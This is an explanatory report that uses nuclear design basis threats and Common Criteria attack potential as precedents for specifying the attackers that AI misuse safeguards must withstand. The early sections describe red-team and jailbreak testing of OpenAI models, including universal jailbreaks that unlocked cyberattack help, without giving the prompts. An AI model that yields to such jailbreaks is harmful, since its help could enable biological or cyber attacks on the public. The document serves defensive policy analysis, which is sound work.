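# Design basis threats and Common Criteria attack potential as precedents for AI adversary models

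## What it means to specify an attacker

An adversary specification is a written description of the attacker that a protection must withstand. Engineers use it to design the protection, and testers use it to judge the result. Nuclear regulators write one for the plants they oversee and call it the design basis threat. Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying security products, uses a related measure called attack potential, which is the effort an attack takes. Companies that build AI models have recently met the same problem, because their strongest models can help people carry out biological, chemical and cyber attacks. The companies put technical barriers around the models to prevent such misuse, and whether those barriers are good enough depends on who is trying to get past them.

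Calling something secure means little without saying which attacker it is secure against. A bicycle lock that stops a passer-by may last seconds against a thief with an angle grinder, and a buyer who reads "secure" on the packet cannot tell which of them the maker had in mind.

### One model and two attackers

Two groups tested the defences of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI released in July 2026, and got opposite results. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the nonprofit FAR.AI assumed a low-effort attacker with a toolkit that automatically recombines known tricks. Its researchers found no technique that reliably got past the defences. They estimated that such an attacker would probably have to spend more than $14,000 to find one, if one exists.

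The UK AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced AI models, had much less trouble. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that in every round of testing, often within hours, the institute's specialists found techniques that unlocked help with cyberattacks and appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact. A company worried about casual users could treat FAR.AI's result as a pass, but one worried about a funded team of experts would have to treat the institute's result as a failure.

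The two groups tested under different conditions, which complicates the comparison. The institute's testers could read the conversation monitor's reasoning, knew the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, and saw immediately how the filters had labelled each attempt. Real attackers have none of this information. OpenAI also worked to fix the specific vulnerabilities that the institute reported before launch, and FAR.AI published almost three weeks after launch, so the two groups may have faced different defences. Still, the institute expected further testing to find similar vulnerabilities. The difference in access also matters when specifying an attacker, because someone has to decide whether the defences must stop attackers with inside knowledge as well as those without it.

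OpenAI has since released a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, which its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly harder to break than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A few weeks earlier, FAR.AI had objected to developers making this kind of comparison, because it shows improvement over last year's model but not whether the new one is secure by any common standard.

### The terms

A misuse safeguard is a measure that stops users from getting dangerous help from an AI model. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, run classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers), and ban accounts that keep trying. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sorts safeguards by where they act. Some stop a user with access from getting harmful output, some keep the person out of the system, and some keep the other two kinds working as new attacks appear.

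A jailbreak is an input or technique that makes an AI system give help its safeguards should block. Many jailbreaks work for one request and fail on the next. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests within a domain, such as biology or cyber, so an attacker does not need to find a new one for each request. OpenAI concentrates on universal jailbreaks in the cyber domain because serious help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, and an attacker who needed a new jailbreak for each exchange would need far more effort.

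Testers define a "universal" jailbreak differently. FAR.AI counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. OpenAI asks whether it carries over to many prohibited requests without a redesign. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) is stricter, requiring that a person or program can apply the jailbreak with trivial effort and that the answers match those of a model with no safeguards. A stricter definition makes it easier to report that nobody found a universal jailbreak, so readers need to know which one the testers used.

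A red team attacks a system with its owner's consent, to find the weaknesses before someone hostile does. In AI testing, its members may be employees, contractors, or outside users whom the developer rewards for getting past the safeguards. The red team stands in for the real attacker, so how much its success or failure proves depends on how closely it resembles that attacker.

Uplift is the help an AI model gives an attacker beyond what the attacker could get from other sources. *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, written before the UK institute was renamed the AI Security Institute, takes existing tools such as internet search as the baseline. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a study in which people without specialist training were asked to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Those who used leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing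 feasible instructions, compared with those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Uplift, like security, depends on who the attacker is, so this figure applies to novices, and uplift for experienced virologists would have to be measured separately.

### What a specification is for

A written description of the attacker gives designers a goal and testers a standard, and it marks where responsibility passes from the defender to someone else.

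Designers need the target because no one can defend against every possible attack. The institute's *Principles* therefore start with turning rules for users into requirements for safeguards. A developer whose usage policy forbids malicious cyberattacks, for example, should write a corresponding requirement for its safeguards, and should preferably specify which attackers it has in mind and what it assumes about them.

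OpenAI did something like this for GPT-5.6. In cybersecurity, it considered states of middling ability, terrorist groups and criminal operations that lack the skill or resources for a catastrophic attack. It also considered moderately skilled individuals and small groups, with little money, who attack poorly protected systems more or less at random. In biology, it worried mainly about novices who want to make known agents, but also about experts.

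The choice of attacker shapes the design of safeguards. OpenAI hypothesizes that someone trying to make a biological weapon would have to return to the model repeatedly for troubleshooting, so frequent refusals and account bans would wear that person down even if one harmful answer slipped through. This design is reasonable against a novice, but it would do much less against an expert who needs only one missing piece of information.

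Without a specified attacker, testers can measure how long safeguards hold but can't judge whether that is long enough. The UK AI Security Institute compared two models released six months apart. Its expert needed 10 minutes to break the earlier model's biological safeguards, using a weakness that was already public. Breaking the later model's safeguards took more than seven hours and a newly invented universal jailbreak. This is clearly an improvement, but whether seven hours is enough depends on the attacker. It may be ample against a novice, who the institute expects would take far longer, though the test didn't measure novices. It is very little against a team that can hire such an expert for a day. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute spent six hours on a universal jailbreak for the cyber safeguards of an earlier OpenAI model,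 and the same uncertainty applies to that result.

Clymer and colleagues show how the rules for a test follow from the definition of the attacker. Their example is a novice, defined as an individual with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000 to spend. The red team must have at least the novice's means, its members must on average be more competent than the novice, and they must have a good reason to try hard. If such a team cannot get through in a given time, the developer has grounds to conclude that the novice could not either.

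FAR.AI's result for GPT-5.6 Sol looks less reassuring next to this definition, because $14,000 is under half of the novice's budget. That figure is a lower bound, so the true cost may well be above $30,000, and FAR.AI used its own toolkit, which an ordinary novice would not have. But the test does not show that the safeguards would stop a novice who was willing to spend the full budget.

Where no common standard exists, each company applies its own. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, complain that developers grade the jailbreaks they receive by criteria they often do not publish, and that a flaw in one company's top class might be rated as minor at another. Both authors work on finding jailbreaks, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, so they have a stake in how companies treat such reports. They partly blame companies' incentive to play down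 bad news. Even without that incentive, two companies could grade the same flaw honestly and still disagree because they had different attackers in mind.

The remaining use of a specification is to settle which attackers the defender must stop. Other attackers are left to the police, the armed forces, another team in the same company, or nobody. The institute's *Principles*, for instance, leave out protection against model theft. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run it without the classifiers, has no account to ban, and can cheaply train away the refusals, so misuse safeguards are close to useless against them. OpenAI assigns protection of the weights to dedicated security teams, which lets the people who build the safeguards concentrate on preventing misuse by users.

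A specification that excludes some attackers needs to justify excluding them. Clymer and colleagues limit their argument to novices who follow one particular route to harm. To draw a conclusion about the model's overall risk, they need the further premise that the model adds no risk of the same kind through other people or other routes. If a skilled group could also use the model to cause mass deaths, safeguards that stop every novice would not reduce that danger. A specification that excludes such a group without justification may simply reflect what the defender had the resources to stop.

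### Describing an attacker, pricing an attack

A design basis threat describes an attacker that the defence must beat. Common Criteria attack potential instead scores the effort an attack requires, and a product passes if every workable attack scores above a set level.

A design basis threat lists the characteristics of people who might try to sabotage a nuclear facility or steal material from it: their numbers, weapons and skills, and any help they have from insiders. The facility's guards, fences and procedures must be able to defeat them. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) writes these descriptions for commercial reactors and requires operators to defend against the attackers in them "with high assurance". It leaves much of the method to the operators, who each design a defence for their own site, and it reviews and approves the plans.

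To rate attack potential, a Common Criteria laboratory starts with the product, such as a smart card, and looks for ways to break it. For each way that works, the evaluators estimate the time, technical skill, knowledge of the product, access to it and equipment required, and combine these into a score. The score measures effort, and money affects it only indirectly. The evaluators do not need to say who the attacker is or what the attacker wants. The product passes if every workable attack scores above the required level.

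A description of an attacker, as in a design basis threat, can be partly translated into a rating of the effort an attack requires, as in Common Criteria, and vice versa. An attacker's budget and skills limit which attacks they can carry out, and a required level of effort rules out everyone who cannot meet it. But the translation loses information. A description can include an employee who opens a door from the inside, or a group that attacks from two sides at once, and the effort either requires is hard to rate. An effort rating can cover attackers whom nobody thought to describe, provided they use a method that the evaluators tried.

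A design basis threat fails when its writers leave out a kind of attacker who later turns up, while an attack potential rating fails when the evaluators miss an easier attack. The second danger is serious for AI models, because testers search an enormous space of possible inputs and can never be sure they have found the easiest attack that works. FAR.AI's researchers acknowledge that finding no universal jailbreak in a model does not certify it as safe.

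The effort an attack takes can also drop overnight. The institute's expert got through in 10 minutes because somebody else had already found the weakness and made it public. Once it was public, a novice could do more than the day before, even though a description of that novice would not have changed. Anyone who relies on such a description therefore has to keep checking what the attacker can obtain. For this reason, Clymer and colleagues want the red team to keep searching social media and black markets for new jailbreaks after the model is on sale, as real users would.

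Work on AI safeguards already includes versions of both approaches. OpenAI describes its likely attackers, and FAR.AI gives prices in dollars. Clymer and colleagues combine the two by describing a novice attacker and measuring safeguards by the hours a red team needs to get past them. To connect those hours to the novice, they have to estimate how long a novice would keep trying before giving up. No red team can observe that, and their calculation takes its inputs from a survey of experts.

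## The attacker that US nuclear power plants must defeat

Since 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has described possible attackers in its published rules (10 CFR 73.1). The NRC reviews this description regularly and revises it when the threat changes. The major revisions have made the attacker stronger, but since 2025 the NRC has been loosening many of the surrounding rules on how plants prepare for this attacker and who checks that they are ready.

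### How the description grew

In 1994 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission added a bomb in a land vehicle to the design basis threat. The next major revision followed the attacks of September 11, 2001. *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the commission's notice publishing the new rule, describes this revision. The commissioners consulted federal, state and local agencies and the industry, and studied intelligence on what potential attackers could do. On April 29, 2003 they ordered power reactors and certain fuel plants to prepare for a stronger attacker. The plants had to strengthen their guard forces, add patrols and barriers, check vehicles farther from the buildings, and screen employees more thoroughly.

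The 2003 orders bound only the companies that received them. After seeing how the orders worked in practice, the commission decided to write their general content into a regulation for whole classes of facility, which also gave the public a chance to comment. In July 2004 a campaign group, the Committee to Bridge the Gap, also petitioned for a revision that would assume an attacker at least as capable as the September 11 hijackers, plus a margin of safety.

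In the Energy Policy Act of August 2005, Congress required the commission to start revising the design basis threat (DBT) and listed 12 factors to consider. Many describe an attacker: several coordinated teams with many members, help from several employees, suicide attacks, attacks by water or air, large explosives, and detailed knowledge of how the plant runs. Others, such as long-lasting fires and the emergency planning that protects people nearby, concern what happens after an attack and would be hard to include in a description of the attacker.

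The law required the commission to consider all 12 factors but did not require it to adopt any of them. Some commenters on the draft accused the commission of skipping factors or putting them off until the final rule. The commission replied that it had considered each one and had never been required to include them all in the rule's text. It published the final rule on March 19, 2007, after receiving 919 comments, and the rule took effect a month later.

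### What the attacker can do

The commission keeps the number of attackers secret. Several commenters wanted it to be close to 19, the number of hijackers on September 11. The commission disagreed, noting that official sources differed on whether the 19 had made one attack or four. The US government's terrorism report for 2001 described four separate but coordinated hijackings, while the Federal Bureau of Investigation counted one act by four teams. If there were four attacks, the largest involved five people. The commission says it considered both views in a statistical analysis it used to set the size of the force.

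The attackers' organization is public. Since 2007, plants have had to prepare for several groups that act together and enter at different points, so the guards cannot all rush to the first breach. The attackers are also willing to kill and die, so a defence cannot rely on making escape impossible.

The old rule described the attackers' weapons with the phrase "up to and including", which set a ceiling. The commission shortened this to "including" to give itself more freedom to decide what the attackers might carry. It kept an older provision on incapacitating agents, chemicals that could disable the guards, so the guards who respond to an attack must have gas masks.

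The attackers may also have help from inside the plant. Congress had asked about help from several employees and attackers with sophisticated knowledge of operations, and the commission covered both in its provisions on insiders. Guards and fences do little against someone with a valid pass, so much of the defence consists of checking and watching staff. Security rules proposed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) would require plants to monitor the trustworthiness of everyone allowed to enter sensitive areas without an escort. The programme would draw on background checks and drug and alcohol testing, and would have to address both passive and active insiders.

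Under the rule, attackers can use vehicles both as transport and as bombs. Before 2007 the rule mentioned only four-wheel-drive vehicles. The commission deleted that limit and added boats as transport. It also made clear that attackers could coordinate a vehicle bomb with an armed assault, and it added waterborne bombs, which they could coordinate in the same way.

The 2007 rule was also the first to explicitly include cyberattack in the threat. Plants must protect the computers that serve safety, security and emergency preparedness against attacks up to and including the DBT. Cybersecurity inspections produced 41 of the 61 security findings at power plants in 2025, and the commission expects that number to fall as the plants' programmes mature.

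Attacks from the air and attacks by enemy states fall outside the description, and both exclusions remain controversial.

### Sabotage and theft

The commission has two design basis threats, one for radiological sabotage and one for theft or diversion of nuclear material. Radiological sabotage means damaging a plant so that it may release radioactive material. Both power reactors and the most sensitive fuel plants must guard against it. The fuel plants must also prevent the theft or diversion of material that could be used in a weapon: plutonium, uranium-233, or uranium enriched to at least 20 percent in uranium-235. The commission oversees two such plants, in Lynchburg, Virginia, and Erwin, Tennessee.

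Saboteurs and thieves have to do different things to succeed. Saboteurs have to defeat a complete target set, which is the smallest combination of equipment and operator actions whose loss would probably cause serious damage to the reactor core or expose the spent fuel. If a pump has a backup, they have to disable the backup as well, so the guards can lose some equipment and still prevent either outcome. Thieves do not need to disable equipment, but they have to reach the nuclear material and get it off the site, which gives the guards a further chance to intervene. A description of the attacker must therefore also state the harm that the defenders have to prevent.

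### The secret half of the specification

The public rule describes in general terms the threat that plants must legally defend against. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission puts the details, such as specific weapons and ammunition, in what it calls adversary characteristics documents. These contain classified material or Safeguards Information, a category of sensitive but unclassified security information. Only people who have clearance and need the documents for their work may read them. The commission describes this split as a compromise that tells the public what types of attack plants must withstand without giving attackers information they could use.

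The split also makes the threat easier to update. Because the protected documents count as guidance, the commission can revise them after one of its periodic threat reviews without changing the regulation, as long as the changes stay within the scope of the public text. It has carried out these reviews with intelligence and law enforcement agencies since 1979. However, outsiders cannot follow the changes, because the commission could raise or lower the number of attackers without changing the public rule.

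In 2016 the commission decided that the "high assurance" the rule demands was functionally equivalent to "reasonable assurance", the standard it uses for reactor safety, and that nobody should apply the security rules as if they demanded zero risk. In practice, the rule requires capabilities rather than a probability. Plants must be able at all times to detect intruders, assess the alarm, intercept the attackers and stop them, and they must have more than one layer of defence.

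The commission also considers what a company's guards can be expected to do when it decides how strong the attacker should be. It calls the DBT a set of features "against which private security forces should reasonably have to defend".

### Testing the guards

The law requires the commission to conduct security evaluations at least once every three years. These must include force-on-force exercises that simulate the DBT as fully as practicable, and the commission must limit any conflict of interest that could influence the result. King (2026), the commission's executive director for operations, quotes these requirements in *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program*.

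The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* describes how the exercises ran in 2025. Inspectors first walked the site, studied the guards' positions, and played out attacks on a model of the plant. They then wrote scenarios aimed at the plant's weak points, with help from active-duty members of the US Special Operations Command. The mock attack therefore drew on far more knowledge of the defences than most real attackers would have. The UK AI Security Institute's testers had a similar advantage when they tested OpenAI's safeguards.

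A mock adversary force then carried out the attack. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has provided both this force and the laser equipment that simulates gunfire, as it noted in its 2026 decision to move away from them. At a power plant, the attackers try to reach enough safety equipment and pretend to destroy it. The plant keeps its normal guards on duty and uses a second guard force for the exercise, so the defenders know that an attack is coming.

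The commission rates an exercise effective if the plant carried out its protective strategy as its approved plans and the rules require, and ineffective if it did not. It rates an exercise marginal if the guards save part of a target set but the attackers reach another part before the guards stop them. It rates an exercise indeterminate if something unusual, such as a serious failure by the people running it, makes the outcome impossible to judge.

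In 2025 the commission carried out 33 exercises at 17 power plants and one fuel plant. It rated 30 as effective, one as marginal and two as ineffective. Bad weather and a lapse in government funding led it to cancel three more. Between 2018 and 2025 it rated eight exercises as ineffective, with no more than two in any year.

These are good results for the industry as a whole, but each plant normally had only two exercises in three years, which is far too few to measure how often it would stop the attacker. A plant that would lose one attack in four would still win both exercises more than half the time. The exercises also have artificial features, such as pauses and simulated explosions, which can favour either side, but they are a good way to find weaknesses.

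A plant that loses an exercise faces modest consequences. It has to put temporary protections in place where necessary and then correct the weakness. All eight ineffective exercises led only to "Green" findings, the lowest of the commission's four grades, which means very low security significance.

### Handing the exercises to the plants

On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the commission to revise its reactor security requirements so that they impose fewer unnecessary burdens and respond to "credible risks". The commission has since changed its inspection programme and proposed a broad revision of its security rules.

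The commission had already changed the exercises at the start of 2026, when it went from running two at each plant every three years to running one and having inspectors watch the plant run another. A month later King recommended going back to two exercises per inspection, because one exercise can end quickly or test only a narrow line of attack.

King also wanted to give plants a larger role. The commission would choose the targets, the routes of attack and the attacker's attributes, and a plant could choose to write the scenario from them, subject to approval. He proposed dropping the labels "effective" and "ineffective", which he thought had encouraged a "win or lose" mindset and arguments over planning. Losing an exercise would no longer count as a finding in itself, but the plant would still have to correct its weaknesses.

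Two further changes did not need the commissioners' approval. The staff planned to cap the number of DBT attributes in any one scenario, using a scoring method that the industry was developing. They would also stop using exercises to test certain tactics that are hard to simulate fairly, such as entry through narrow passages that cross the security boundary. The staff argued that scenarios with too many attributes had become unrealistic and that a private guard force should face a reasonable challenge. King conceded that the cap could create a perception that exercises no longer test the full DBT. The concern seems justified, because plants could then pass against an attacker weaker than the one in the specification. The staff replied that exercises would still simulate the DBT as fully as practicable, and that other inspections would cover the vulnerabilities that exercises no longer tested.

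The commissioners went further than King on who should run the exercises. On April 3, 2026, they approved a security inspection programme that needs about half the resources of the old one, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program*. *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the decision phases out commission-led exercises by 2028. The agency's report to Congress puts the change after the 2026–2028 cycle, when inspectors would observe a single exercise that the plant conducts. King's staff had considered two exercises the best number and had intended the commission to evaluate both.

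Critics object to the loss of independence. The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), points out that Congress mandated the programme after September 11, and links the decision to interference by the Trump administration. The law requires the commission to conduct the evaluations and to limit conflicts of interest, and a plant that runs its own exercise has an interest in doing well. Whether the new arrangement satisfies the law may depend on how closely inspectors control the scenario and the choice of attackers. The commissioners told their staff to look for unintended consequences during the transition and to adjust oversight promptly if plants' performance declines, but evidence of a decline would come partly from exercises that the plants run themselves.

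### The proposed security rules

The commission's other response is the proposal that it published in June 2026. It leaves 10 CFR 73.1 alone, so the public description of the attacker would stay the same. What would change is how plants have to prepare for that attacker:

| Requirement for power reactors | Existing rule | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of protection | High assurance | Reasonable assurance |
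| Harm to prevent | Significant core damage and sabotage of spent fuel | A release of radioactive material above set dose limits |
| Armed responders | At least ten | A number that each plant works out for itself |
| Full force-on-force exercise for each guard | Every year | Every three years |
| Tactical response drills | Four a year | Two a year |

The new standard of protection would matter least, since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission already treats the two phrases as equivalent. The changes to staffing and training would be more substantial. Every plant would still have to hold one full exercise a year, but a guard could go three years without taking part in one. The commission argues that the plants have mature training programmes and that full exercises are the most expensive part of them. With prior approval, a plant could rely entirely on the police or other armed responders from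 outside, provided its barriers could delay the attackers long enough for help to arrive.

Other parts of the proposal would change which facilities must defend against the DBT. A reactor's owner could analyse whether the attacker could cause a release above the dose limits even if there were no guards, alarms or action by the operators. If not, the plant would be exempt from most of the physical security requirements, although separate rules, including those on cybersecurity, would still apply. The commission expects such alternatives to suit mainly new kinds of reactor with security built into the design. For these plants, the DBT would help decide whether they need guards, and the secret details of the attacker's capabilities would matter even more. Some stores of spent fuel could also switch to separate rules that do not require protection against the DBT.

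Existing plants could choose to keep their present arrangements. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimates that the whole package, which also covers matters such as drug testing, would save the industry between $557 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate. In the commission's *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements*, its chairman, Ho Nieh, defends the change by saying that the old rules reflect past threats and technologies. The Union of Concerned Scientists counters in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that the proposal would let owners dramatically weaken their defences to save money.

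Both could be partly right. Modern cameras may well work better than the lighting levels the old rules prescribe, and a plant may need more or fewer than ten responders. But fixed minimums are easy for an inspector to check. Without them, more depends on the plants' own analyses and on realistic exercises, and the commission is about to stop running the exercises.

The public could comment on the security rule until July 27, 2026. The rule was apparently still pending on October 28, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) reported that the commission had finalized its first major change to reactor regulations under the order. That change was a different rule, on the evidence that companies can use to license new reactors.

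## The dispute over which attackers to leave out

Nuclear plants in the United States do not have to defeat an attacker stronger than the one in the design basis threat (DBT). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets that limit at what it considers reasonable to expect of private guards. Its critics want the limit to depend on what attackers can do. The two sides have argued most about hijacked airliners, which the commission kept out of the DBT even after September 11, 2001.

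### Enemies of the United States

In 1967, amid fears that Cuba might attack nuclear plants in Florida, the Atomic Energy Commission adopted a rule that plants need not defend against an enemy of the United States (10 CFR 50.13). Its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, later explained that private owners were not responsible for stopping attacks that typically only a foreign military could carry out. *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (Holt and Andrews 2008), a report for Congress, says the first DBT, in the late 1970s, reflected the same principle.

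The principle is easy to apply to bombers and warships but much harder to apply to terrorists. During the 2007 revision of the DBT, some commenters asked why al-Qaeda did not count as an enemy of the United States. Industry representatives argued that any attacker stronger than the current one would conflict with the 1967 rule. The commission told both groups that the DBT describes what attackers can do, regardless of who they are or who sponsors them. The commission could therefore strengthen the attacker in the DBT without changing the 1967 rule, for example if private guards gained better means of defence.

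Two years later, the NRC relied on the 1967 rule after all. It gave two reasons for leaving aircraft out of the DBT: private guards cannot legally own the weapons needed to stop one, and a deliberate crash is "in the nature of an attack by an enemy of the United States". The second reason is hard to reconcile with the purpose of the 1967 rule, because the September 11 hijackers carried box cutters and needed no foreign military. If "enemy" means anyone who wages war on the country, it could also cover terrorists who attack on foot with rifles, but the DBT includes them.

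### What to expect of a private guard force

To set the DBT, the commission's staff study tactics that potential attackers have used, discussed or trained for, and intelligence and law enforcement agencies review the results. To choose the number of attackers, the staff analysed the size of terrorist groups in hundreds of attacks over several years, including a few unusually large ones. The commission then limits the DBT to the largest attacker that it thinks private guards can reasonably be expected to defeat.

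The commission defends this limit mainly by citing weapons law. Guards generally have access only to weapons that civilians can own. In 2005 Congress gave the commission power to authorize more sophisticated ones, but the most powerful remain reserved for the military and the police. The commission considers it unreasonable to make plants responsible for an attacker whom only those weapons could stop.

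In *Brief for Petitioners* (2007), Nelson and Rosenbaum, lawyers for the campaign group Public Citizen, objected to the test. They argued that the commission had never adequately explained how it decides what is reasonable, that the test lets cost limit the public's protection, and that a plant could meet the test and still leave the public inadequately protected.

The argument about cost matters because a federal appeals court ruled in 1987 that the commission may not consider economic factors when deciding what counts as adequate protection. The commission accepted the ruling and denied that cost had influenced the design basis threat. It said it had relied on threat assessments, its own experience and the legal limits on guards' weapons.

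Those legal limits explain why a plant has no anti-aircraft missiles, but not how many ground attackers it must be prepared to stop. A plant could prepare for twice as many by hiring more guards and building stronger barriers, and the main obstacle would be the expense. If the commission's idea of what is reasonable lowered the number, cost was probably the main reason. If it did not, the number came from the threat analysis alone, and the critics' complaint is much weaker. Outsiders cannot tell which is true because the number is secret. The commission also acknowledged that relative costs may play a part in the secret guidance, though only in choosing between ways of implementing a requirement.

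Commissioner Gregory Jaczko proposed a clearer limit in his vote on the rule, which appears in the NRC's *Final Rulemaking to Revise 10 CFR 73.1, Design Basis Threat (DBT) Requirements* (2007). He thought the duty of private guards should end where the government would otherwise have to promote private paramilitary forces, and that financial constraints should not affect that limit. He also wanted the commission to publish its criteria for deciding which capabilities to include. When members of the public made similar complaints, the commission replied that detailed criteria would restrict its judgment too much. That is a weak reason for keeping the method vague. Attackers could use the number of opponents guards are expected to face to plan an assault, but they would learn little from reading how the commission weighs threats against guards' abilities.

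Setting the level purely by the threat would not be simple either. The commission points out that people can imagine endless attacks, so somebody has to decide which are too unlikely to include. But a threat assessment that ignored the defenders' means would at least show how much of the threat the guards don't cover, and Congress could then decide whether to pay for more protection or accept the danger. The public cannot see that gap when the commission combines its judgments of the threat and of the defenders' means in one secret number.

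Commissioner Edward McGaffigan argued that the difference matters less than critics think, because the plants could defeat attackers well beyond the DBT. They employed about 8,000 security officers at 64 sites, or roughly 25 per shift at each site, who would fight from protected positions behind several layers of barriers. He also thought the police would probably notice a large group training together for such an attack. Both points are plausible, but force-on-force exercises simulate the DBT, so the results give little evidence of how well the guards would do against a larger force.

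### The staff's recommendations and the industry

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the commission's revision of the DBT in a March 2006 report, GAO-06-388. According to Holt and Andrews, GAO found the process generally logical and well defined, with trained staff screening intelligence for terrorist capabilities that might belong in the DBT. The resulting DBT generally, but not always, matched the threat assessment staff's original recommendations. In the report's title, GAO called for the process to be improved.

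The commissioners can disagree with their staff. They could depart from the recommendations because they have better intelligence, or because of pressure from the companies that would have to pay for stronger defences. The commission consulted the industry before it strengthened the DBT by order in 2003, but the public had no chance to comment on those orders.

The same concern arose when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned the orders into a regulation. It gave drafts of the secret guidance to plant owners and to the Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry. Some commenters objected that these companies could influence the rule in private. The commission answered that the institute had the necessary clearance and needed the documents to help plants plan their defences. New Jersey and Illinois had also received them. The commission said it had neither received nor considered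 any non-public comments on the rule.

This answer leaves open whether the industry commented on the guidance. A draft of the reply in the NRC commissioners' voting record stated that the staff had shared the documents partly "to get specific comments" on them, but the published version omits that statement. Companies that could comment on the guidance had a chance to influence details of the attacker that the public could not read.

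### The refusal to include aircraft

The designers of the reactors running in 2001 had not analysed deliberate crashes by large airliners full of fuel. A year after September 11, al-Jazeera broadcast an interview containing a statement that al-Qaeda had at first planned to include a nuclear plant among its targets.

In its 2004 petition, the Committee to Bridge the Gap asked the commission to add air attacks to the DBT and to require "beamhenges", shields of steel beams and cables around vulnerable buildings. About 820 of the 919 comments on the proposed rule supported this idea or a similar one. Congress had also told the commission in 2005 to consider threats from the air, and the commission did so but left them out of the DBT.

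The Nuclear Regulatory Commission argued that shooting down an airliner is a job for the military. Plant guards would have very little time to establish that an aircraft was hostile and get permission to fire, and they might kill people living nearby. The Commission therefore relied on airport security and the armed forces to prevent an attack, and on the plants to limit the damage if one succeeded. In 2002 it had ordered plants to prepare for large fires and explosions, including those from an aircraft crash.

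This is a good argument against giving guards missiles, but the petition asked for steel barriers, which don't require guards to fire anything. McGaffigan acknowledged that the campaign groups agreed with him about missiles and fighter planes. He and the commission answered that the DBT describes attackers, so requirements for barriers belong in a separate rule. But in the same revision, the commission added bombs carried by boat to the DBT and left the barriers against them to that separate rule, so it could have done the same for aircraft.

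The commission's stronger reply was that the plants did not need the barriers. It had studied a limited number of plants in detail and found that a crash was unlikely to both damage the reactor core and release enough radioactivity to affect public health. Even then, operators would have time to act. McGaffigan wrote that in the vast majority of cases a crash would be only a very expensive industrial accident, and that beamhenges would add "almost no additional protection at exorbitant cost".

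His mention of cost does not by itself show that the commission broke the law, since it may weigh the cost of measures that go beyond adequate protection. But the case against barriers then depends on the finding that the plants were already adequately protected, and outsiders could not check the detailed studies behind that finding. The emergency measures also took time to become reliable. Inspections in 2002 and 2003, together with further studies, showed significant differences between plants. The commission issued more guidance, inspected every plant again in 2005 and ordered additional measures in 2006.

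Jaczko, the only commissioner to vote against part of the 2007 rule, accepted its exclusion of aircraft used as weapons because plants had to prepare for the resulting fires and explosions. He objected that the rule did not cover attackers who arrive by air and then fight on the ground, and that it did not make clear that attackers might use several vehicle bombs. He also wanted the commission to require new plants to withstand a crash by a commercial airliner.

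### The lawsuit

Public Citizen and San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a California community group, had already sued the commission in 2003 for changing the DBT without public comment. Public Citizen says the case became moot when the commission agreed to write a new rule through the normal procedure. In May 2007 the two groups challenged the new rule in the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. New York also brought a challenge, and California supported them.

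According to the court's opinion in *Public Citizen v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Hall, 2009), the challengers claimed that the commission had acted arbitrarily and unlawfully by leaving air attacks out of its design basis threat rule. Nelson and Rosenbaum added that the commission had withheld critical facts from the public and failed to explain why the rule would have no significant effect on the environment.

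The court denied the challengers' petition for review on July 24, 2009, according to ELR's *Public Citizen v. NRC* (2009). The judges accepted the commission's view that private guards cannot be expected to engage every threat. According to Courthouse News, they reasoned that "adequate protection" does not mean "absolute protection", so the law does not require plants to defend against every possible attack. They acknowledged that the commission had introduced protection against car bombs after the 1993 attack on the World Trade Center, but upheld its decision on aircraft. Judge Thomas dissented in part.

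The court held only that the commission could lawfully exclude air attacks, not that the exclusion was wise or that the plants would survive a crash. An agency can win such a case by showing that it considered what the law required and had acceptable reasons for its choice.

### A separate rule for new reactors

By the time the court ruled, the NRC had adopted part of what the critics wanted, but only for new reactors. In June 2009 it published a rule requiring their designers to assess what would happen if a large commercial aircraft hit the plant. Designers must use realistic analysis to show that, with less reliance on operators, the reactor core would stay cooled or the containment building would stay intact. They must also show that the spent fuel would stay cooled or its pool would stay intact.

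The commission made the rule stricter after public comment. The draft had asked designers to avoid or limit damage "to the extent practicable", but the final rule sets results that every design must achieve. The commission also extended the rule to new plants built to four designs it had already certified. Some designers had started early. Holt and Andrews describe Westinghouse's 2007 proposal to line the inside and outside of one reactor's concrete containment with steel plates.

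The rule specifies an impact instead of an attacker, so the designer does not need to ask who is flying the aircraft or whether guards could stop it. The commission sets the characteristics of the impact and does not link them to its threat assessments, which gives designers a stable requirement. But the rule would not automatically become stricter if attackers gained access to something more destructive.

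Existing plants did not have to meet the new requirements. The commission regarded the rule as an improvement beyond adequate protection. It concluded that existing plants were safe enough with their emergency measures, but did not claim that they would meet the stricter standard. One practical reason to exempt them is that thickening a wall in a new plant's design costs much less than rebuilding one around a working reactor.

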